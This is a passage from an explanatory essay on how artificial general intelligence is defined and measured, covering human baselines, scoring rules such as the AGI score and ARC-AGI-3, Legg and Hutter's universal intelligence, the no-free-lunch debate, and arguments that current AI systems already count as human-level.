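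The comparison also depends on the machine's tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit the odd result that the same underlying model counts as more intelligent when its makers attach better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

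A system that matches human skill may still be of no use if it is too slow or too expensive. A system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours to produce the same fix. Few clients would switch to a system that did a lawyer's work equally well for ten times the lawyer's fee.

The amount of training is also a condition of the comparison. Morris and colleagues report that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can and isn't specialised for particular ones. A system that knew how to do every existing job at its release but could learn nothing afterwards might meet many other definitions, but not his.

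### Reliability and the combining rule

The ten-field system's score of 80 could mean that all its work is fairly good, or that four answers in five are perfect and the fifth is useless. Few people would want the second kind of system to prescribe medicine. Unreliability is a bigger problem in tasks with many steps. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), if its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison needs a human error rate and some idea of how often people and the system notice their own errors.

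Majumdar offers two ways to turn results into a single number. One is the average over all the tasks. The other is the highest score that the system reaches on nearly all of them, where the user decides how many exceptions to allow. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine of the ten fields and 40 in the last. Its average is 94, which is better than any specialist's score in any field. By the second method, its score is a superhuman 100 if the user allows exceptions on 10 per cent of tasks. If the user allows only 5 per cent, the same system scores 40, which is worse than an untrained person's score.

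*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a worst-case rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system's score in a family is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family, and the system reaches a given level only if it clears the threshold in every family. Morris and colleagues are more lenient. They require a "Competent" system to reach the median on "most" tasks. They don't give a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100, since individual people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent.

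Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep the results separate. They divide thinking into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and reasoning, and record what share of the human sample a system beats on each. Such a profile can show weaknesses that an average would hide. They say that a system above the median on all ten matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people in the sample would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real share must be larger because people's abilities are correlated, but a system that met this standard would still be more well-rounded than most people.

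### What the main definitions settle

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on what a system can do and that economic value gives researchers something to measure. They object that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that the wording seems to count a system as AGI only after companies put it to work. A law or a public outcry could then delay AGI without changing the technology.

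OpenAI's charter doesn't say which humans the system must outperform or whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that physical work probably doesn't count, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that it is also unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

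"Most work" could also mean either the work people do today or the work they do when the AI is assessed. In 1800 most work was farm work, much of which machines now do in rich countries. If the term covers only today's jobs, AI could one day do most of them while people are busy with jobs that don't exist yet. If it changes with the economy, people may keep moving to whatever AI does badly, and AI might never do "most" work even as it does more each year. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. More recently, heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that new principles from the company shift the emphasis from the long-term risks of AGI to AI as a tool that is already changing society.

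"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate, six-step scale: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully independent agent. More capable systems make the higher steps possible, but people may still choose a lower one. A learner driver, for example, may need an ordinary car even when perfect self-driving cars exist. A company could have an "Exceptional AGI" that it uses only as a consultant, and it is debatable whether such a system would be "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's sense. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's threshold is closest to their "Exceptional" level. They consider "Competent", two levels lower, the best match for most older definitions.

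Legg now distinguishes two kinds of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Under the test Legg proposes, a system must pass a set of all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its inner workings must search for months without finding a weakness. The test is demanding, but the standard is fairly low because most people can't do most skilled jobs. A system could be a minimal AGI without being able to work as an accountant or a chemist. The definition also leaves unclear whether "typically" covers tasks such as driving or speaking a second language, which many adults can do and many others can't.

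In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist Marcus quotes a similar definition from Legg: "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus complains that this moves the goalposts, an accusation usually made against sceptics, because it is not quite how he and Legg had discussed AGI in public a year earlier.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They measure this with a percentage score based on psychological tests. Most readers can picture such an adult, but a well-educated historian and a well-educated engineer know different things, and it isn't obvious whether the system has to match one of them or both.

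The remaining two definitions come from forecasting. Recent surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues also give an older, much weaker wording, which requires only that machines can do most professions at least as well as "a typical human" and sets no condition on cost. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Sarma and colleagues add that it could automate nearly all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", which leaves open how expensive it may be.

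The table compares the definitions on the five choices.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Conditions | Reliability | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | High autonomy; cost not stated | Not stated | "Most" work |
| Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Median of adults with the skill | Non-physical tasks, including learning | Tools left open; autonomy on a separate scale | No set figure | "Most" tasks |
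| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | Cognitive tasks people typically do | Months of testing with full access | No weakness found | All typical tasks |
| Well-educated adult | A well-educated adult | Core cognitive abilities | Not stated | Not stated | Full marks on the score |
| HLMI (recent surveys) | Human workers | Every task | No human help; cheaper than workers | Not stated | Every task |
| TED-AI | The best professionals | Cognitive tasks, including learning | "Adequate resources" | Not stated | "Virtually all" tasks |

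The reliability column is the emptiest. Only Legg's test covers reliability in any definite way, and it involves a search for weaknesses without setting an acceptable error rate.

The ten-field system would meet the standard for minimal AGI, which is about 50 in every field, and probably that of a well-educated adult. It would fail TED-AI and the recent version of HLMI, because specialists do better in every field. It would pass the older version of HLMI if "a typical human" means a member of the public, but not if it means a typical member of the profession. Under OpenAI's definition, the result depends on how people organise their work. The system would fail if specialists do most of the work, but it might pass in an economy where most jobs mix several fields and people work alone.

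### What a sound human baseline needs

Even a complete definition is of little use unless someone measures how well people do. Researchers often don't do this, or don't report it properly. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants, and 21 gave both. Only one paper stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The review covers a single kind of test, and Kang and colleagues stress that poor reporting doesn't prove the original studies were careless. But other researchers can't repeat a comparison without knowing how it was done.

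In a study by Kang and colleagues, people with unlimited time who saw the question first scored 87.5 per cent on a test called Winoground, close to the published human score of 89.5. On V\*, which asks about small details in large images, the study's participants scored 60.6 per cent, far below the published human score of about 99. The two V\* figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new study used a sample of 96 questions, fewer answer options and a fixed image size. Still, a model that scored 80 per cent on V\* would be well below the published human baseline but well above the new one.

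The people in a human baseline should match the claim being made. The broad adult sample that Burnell and colleagues propose suits a claim about ordinary people but not one about professionals. If a company says its model matches experts, readers need to know the experts' field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and to give some other point of comparison.

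People also need a reason to try. Participants who earn the same for any answer may click through a long, dull test, and their low scores will make the AI look better by comparison. Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks and accepted people who failed no more than two. Of the 100 online participants in the main study, 84 passed all eight. In a follow-up with 34 people, the team excluded one for clicking through. Such checks catch inattentive people, but they can't show that everyone else did their best. Paying extra for correct answers would probably help.

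Burnell and colleagues say that people and models should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Answer format can affect scores substantially. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options to 192 questions that had offered only two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. A model's score on four-option questions should therefore not be compared with people's scores on two-option versions. Burnell and colleagues also want test questions that developers have never seen, because published questions and their answers may be in a model's training data. Under the STREAM standard, developers should report any differences in conditions that they cannot eliminate.

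The number of participants needed depends on the claim. A few dozen people can give a rough idea of the median, but the top of the range is much harder to measure. A random sample of 20 people has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 100 people the chance is 63 per cent, and it takes about 300 to reach 95 per cent. A system that beats all 20 members of a small panel may therefore be well short of "Exceptional" in the Levels of AGI. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They would want further checks before drawing conclusions even from a system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. For professional work, a good estimate could require hundreds of skilled people to spend hours or days on each task. TED-AI would be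 even harder to confirm because its standard is the best professionals in nearly every field, whom a random sample is most likely to miss.

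## How can general intelligence be measured, with or without humans as the yardstick?

A human baseline shows how well people do on a test, but someone still has to choose tests that together measure general intelligence. One way is to test AI systems on the mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people over more than a century of research. Two older proposals don't rely on a list of human abilities. Universal intelligence rates any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, by how well it would do across every environment a computer could simulate. Skill-acquisition efficiency measures how little practice a system needs to get good at something new.

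### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues turn their standard of a well-educated adult into a percentage score. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and make each worth 10 per cent of the total. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and looking for clusters in the results. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on the same ability.

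| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
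| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still lists scores for only these two models, so the 57 per cent score is for a model more than a year old.

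The score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, and anyone can grade a system on them with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the score from going out of date with a particular benchmark, but two graders can reach different totals. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, not someone with a college degree, so the standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests.

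Both models scored zero for memory storage because neither could go on learning from its conversations, so users had to explain the same background each time. Developers compensate by giving a model very long texts to work from, such as all the code for a program. They also attach search engines so that it makes up fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing abilities, partly because long texts take a lot of computing power to process and are inadequate for work that builds up over weeks. But people keep diaries and look things up too. Millière and Rathkopf judged unfamiliar methods by how general and flexible they are, and by that rule a workaround should earn credit to the extent that it works.

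### What the average hides

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. One can see how much this matters by recomputing GPT-5's total with the generalised mean:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here the x_i are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scored 57 in every ability would get 57 whatever the value of *p*.

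GPT-5 would not, because its score for memory storage is zero, which makes the product of the ten scores zero and therefore the geometric mean zero too. The table gives the results in per cent, along with two variations. In one, GPT-5 gets 3 out of 10 for memory storage and everything else stays the same. In the other, storage and retrieval count as a single ability, with a score of 4 out of 20.

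| Kind of mean | GPT-5 as scored | With 3 out of 10 for storage | With the two memory abilities merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 57 | 60 | 61 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 49 | 46 |

The ordinary average hides the zero, but the geometric mean is hardly a fair summary either. Three extra points out of 100 raise it from 0 to 54. Changing the boundary between two kinds of memory has the same effect, even though the model stays the same. The more finely abilities are divided, the more likely one of them is to score zero.

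*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single one. This gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. Fourati starts from a slightly different total for GPT-5 (58 per cent instead of 57) and replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks so that the formulas still work. Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16 per cent, although the true value is zero. Using one thousandth instead would have given about 31 per cent. The overall score of 24 per cent is less sensitive to the replacement and drops only to about 22 per cent if the zero stays a zero.

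But most of the difference between 57 and 24 comes from GPT-5's score for storage. Giving it the same 3 out of 10 there would raise Fourati's measure to about 54. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get 90 on the ordinary average but only about 36 on Fourati's measure.

Whether it deserves the 90 or the 36 depends on how much the abilities rely on one another. Fourati argues that they are interdependent, so the weakest limits the whole, as when weak working memory limits a person's reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar comparison with an engine, and warns that a system scoring 90 per cent with no memory storage would be badly impaired. The argument is convincing for memory, which nearly any long project needs, but much less so for hearing. A profoundly deaf historian might score zero on auditory processing, and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody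 would conclude that the historian lacked general intelligence.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar visual patterns, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the 24 per cent and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and the designers of ARC-AGI-2 could have made it easier or harder. It is probably best to publish the whole profile alongside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend.

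### Can a theory about people be applied to machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes differences between people, which limits what it can reveal about machines. Its method finds an ability only if some people have more of it than others. For years, language models made mistakes when counting the letters in short words. Almost every literate adult can do this, so a test of it would produce nearly identical scores, and the method would be likely to miss the ability.

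Test scores can also mean something different for a machine than for a person. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory in other respects, so psychologists can use a short test to estimate a broad ability. A computer can reverse a billion digits, but we can't infer anything from this about the rest of its memory. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, noted that people once regarded memory and arithmetic tasks like these as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that they are trivial for machines.

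*A Definition of AGI* cites two studies in which a wide variety of AI abilities rose with the amount of computing power used in training. These results show that bigger models tend to be better at many things, but not that their abilities divide into the same ten categories as people's do.

The theory therefore works better as a checklist than as a model of how an artificial mind works. A checklist of what people can do is enough to judge whether a machine can do the same things, as long as the tests check each ability directly rather than infer it from another. The theory gives no reason to weight the ten abilities equally. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of memory storage, for example, would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to 52 per cent.

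The list of abilities can vary considerably between frameworks. The one that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 also has ten, but draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, problem solving, and social cognition. GPT-5's only perfect scores were for mathematics and for reading and writing, neither of which is a separate ability in DeepMind's list. That list also treats memory as a single ability, so the zero that dominates Fourati's calculation might not appear.

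Burnell and colleagues call their list of abilities a hypothesis about what will matter for general intelligence in AI. Their method ranks a system against a sample of adults on each ability. This avoids arbitrary marks out of ten, since "better than 80 per cent of the sample" means the same for attention as for reasoning. The main obstacle is a lack of good tests. When the framework appeared, its makers announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities where existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

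### Universal intelligence

A scale based on human results also works poorly above the human range. IQ, for instance, expresses a person's performance relative to other people. Legg and Hutter thought a relative scale unsuitable for machines, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and their range of performance would keep changing with technology. They wanted an absolute measure that would apply to anything with a goal.

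Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined each part mathematically. The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is.

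Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

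The agent's value in an environment, V_μ^π, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1. They also require that a computer could simulate the environment, including any chance events.

This leaves infinitely many environments, and no way to give them all the same weight, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They measure the complexity of an environment, K(μ), by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K(μ)). Universal intelligence, Υ (the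 Greek letter upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of the agent's values over all the environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, and the 10-bit program describes chess. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that plays perfectly and can do nothing else scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that gets half the possible reward in the two easy environments and none at chess scores 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/32, or about 0.078, 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

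Agents that remember more or plan further ahead rank higher. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small immediate reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest forever, apart from the occasional random move. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

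Like any other agent, a person would have some value of Υ, and "human-level" would mean a range of values somewhere below AIXI's. Legg and Hutter didn't know where that range would be. They thought people would do well in extremely simple environments, but that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

### Why nobody can calculate it

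Υ can't be computed. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a test from the definition was not easy. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments.

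Legg and Hutter replied in advance that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every regularity, but the definition still helps people design better tests for randomness. This is a reasonable defence of Υ as a theory of what intelligence is, but it isn't much help to someone who wants to know whether a particular system has reached the human level.

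A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the computer or programming language it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines can add only a fixed number of bits to any description, enough for a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But even one extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose that on a different reference machine the single digit 1 means "chess", and every other program is the same as before with a 0 in front. The two easy environments now need 4 and 6 bits, and chess needs only one. The chess computer scores 0.5 and the simple learner about 0.04, which reverses their ranking. This machine is contrived, but nothing in the formula excludes contrived machines, and "reasonable" is a human judgement.

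*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity. They base this preference on Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and point out that IQ tests already reward it. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

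The example shows that people regard a preference for simple explanations as intelligent, but not that success in simple environments should count for so much more than success in complicated ones. The environments that matter most to people, such as a hospital or a marriage, are complicated, so success in them would add almost nothing to a system's Υ score. Legg later went back to comparing machines with people in his definitions of AGI, including "minimal AGI".

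### Intelligence as the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, rather than the skill itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes his definition, which weighs the skills a system gains over a range of tasks against what it knew or had built in at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. If one person learns a card game in ten rounds and another needs a thousand to play equally well, the first is more intelligent in this sense, provided that neither had played anything similar. Deep Blue's skill at chess is weak evidence of intelligence because its engineers built in so much of that skill.

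This makes intelligence much harder to test, since a test has to control for what the test-taker already knows. Chollet's answer was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on ideas that people pick up very early, such as objects and basic geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible rules, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

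Tests like this become less informative as models train for them. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers and train on the results, after which the model is relying on practice instead of working out each puzzle afresh. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the puzzles nor their colour code. The model must therefore have seen them in training.

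### How ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games in place of fixed puzzles. Each of the 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, which get harder because later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

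The designers tried to make experience with one game of little use in another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical check based on program length. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions together, the games are probably too similar. Only 25 games are public. The other 110, which are harder and deliberately different, are for official testing.

The score is based on actions, not time. If a typical human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. ARC Prize's current rules cap the score for each level at 115 per cent, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

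Oddly, these rules can give an AI that finishes a game a lower score than one that doesn't. An AI that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67 per cent. An AI that finishes all five but always needs twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. A low score may therefore mean that an AI learned slowly rather than that it failed to learn.

The formula counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The paper acknowledges that data, time, computing power and risk are also resources that an intelligent system might economise on, and calls its decision to count only actions "opinionated". Counting actions seems a sensible way to measure how much a system learns from each experience, but it doesn't show whether the system is as efficient as a person in any other respect.

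The human results also need care, because the headline finding that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. For the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, the published results show that 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or about 42 per cent.

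On each level, the AI has to match the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, so people who got stuck don't affect the standard. In the public game sp80, only two of the 12 players reached the end, and the standard for the last level is the higher of their two action counts. An AI with a perfect score has met the standard on every level of every game. Very few members of the public could do that, so the test is harder than the phrase "human baseline" might suggest.

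Test results also depend on what counts as the AI. Outside researchers wrote a harness (software that surrounds a model and guides its work) after studying three of the public games. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores achieved with such aids mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote them. The foundation's official results exclude systems specially prepared for the games, and its human players also arrived without preparation. The exclusion fits Chollet's definition but is hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see everything that went into a model's training.

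When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. By November 2026, several scored close to 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. After GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline, ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming that AGI had been achieved.

That caution follows from how the foundation uses its tests. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no finite set of games can establish that a system has this ability. The designers build each test around something that people still learn easily and machines don't, and when machines catch up, they look for something else. Failing is good evidence that a system falls short of the definition, but passing shows only that one known gap has closed. On this approach, AGI would arrive when the designers could find no more gaps,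 although they could never be sure that none remained.

### Is anything truly general?

Some researchers think every attempt to measure generality is mistaken, because nothing is general. Their best-known argument uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is roughly that no method of solving problems is better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally.

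Suppose someone has to guess the third digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s after seeing the first two. Each of the four possible beginnings can be followed by 0 or 1, so there are eight possible sequences, and every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of them. For example, it may seem sensible to expect a repeated digit to continue, but guessing 0 after 0, 0 is right for 0, 0, 0 and wrong for 0, 0, 1.

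*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose four authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, uses the theorem to argue against any definition that requires success at literally everything. It also argues that a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, because a system has finite energy, and if it divides this among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.

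LeCun and his co-authors don't think humans are general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is superb compared with other people, but an ordinary computer can run programs that play far better, so in their view he only looks good because humans as a group are bad at chess. They argue that evolution fitted people to a small set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't see which abilities they lack.

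Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a human brain, like a computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* replies that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The reply is correct, but it applies equally to any physical system, including the fastest computer, so if "general" meant able to do everything, nothing would be general. The word doesn't have that meaning in ordinary use, as in "general hospital".

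The theorem also has little practical force, because the real world is not a uniform sample of possible problems. In the example with digits, if a repeated digit continues 90 per cent of the time, someone who expects it to continue will be right nine times out of ten after a repeat, and someone who expects a change will be right once. The world is full of such regularities. Objects stay where they are, the sun rises every day, and words follow rules of grammar. A system that learns these regularities well can be better than another at a vast range of real problems, even though the two would tie over all logically possible problems. The theorem would matter in practice only if the world had no more pattern than a series of coin tosses, and in that case nobody could learn anything.

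Universal intelligence avoids the theorem in the same way, by giving simple environments more weight. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* calls Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible" because no system could perform strongly in all computable environments. But Υ is a scale, and it can be useful even if no system reaches the top. Its problems are that it is incomputable and has no agreed reference machine.

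Majumdar's more modest point still holds. Generality always depends on a choice of tasks and weights, and that choice can't be neutral, though it can be good or bad for a given purpose.

The resource argument is partly right in practice. A program that only plays chess can still be better at chess and far cheaper than a system that also writes poetry and reads X-rays. But the argument assumes that tasks compete for resources and share nothing. Learning to read helps with law, medicine and cookery, so a system that learns many tasks may need far fewer resources for each than a system that learns one from scratch.

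The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. The measure would be how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This has much in common with Chollet's idea, and it has an advantage over long lists of skills because nobody has to test a system on every task in advance. It also avoids treating the human level as a ceiling.

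The proposal, however, has the same difficulties it finds in AGI. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no system could adapt quickly to every possible task, so the word "important" has to narrow the range. The same restriction would make most definitions of AGI defensible too. LeCun and his co-authors don't list the important tasks or say how fast a system must learn them. They also object to using humanity as the model of generality, yet a system meets their standard by exceeding humans at tasks that matter to humans.

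## Do current AI systems count as human-level?

There is no agreed measure of general intelligence, but some researchers think the evidence is already good enough to say that machines have it. The fullest recent argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work on machine learning, language and data science. Seven months later, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia also said that AGI had arrived, but they gave much less argument for it.

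### The case for yes

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that the language models of the time were already general in their topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data, and in being "instructable". They especially stressed the last of these. A user can describe a new task to a language model, even an invented task such as listing "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters (love and hate), whereas a narrow system does only what its engineers trained it to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models with ENIAC, a slow, unreliable computer from 1945 that is now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic one.

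Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of AGI and look for breadth, meaning ability in many areas, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. According to Johnson, they also say that general intelligence doesn't require a system to be perfect, master every field, think as people do or exceed them, because we demand none of this from a person. A physicist who knows no number theory is still generally intelligent. The comparison is with individuals, so the imaginary system that scored 80 in all ten fields would pass easily, even though a specialist would beat it in each one.

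They judge machines as we judge each other. We infer that colleagues understand something from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Daily Nous quotes them as accepting that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They think clear cases are enough to go on, since people obviously have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

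They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

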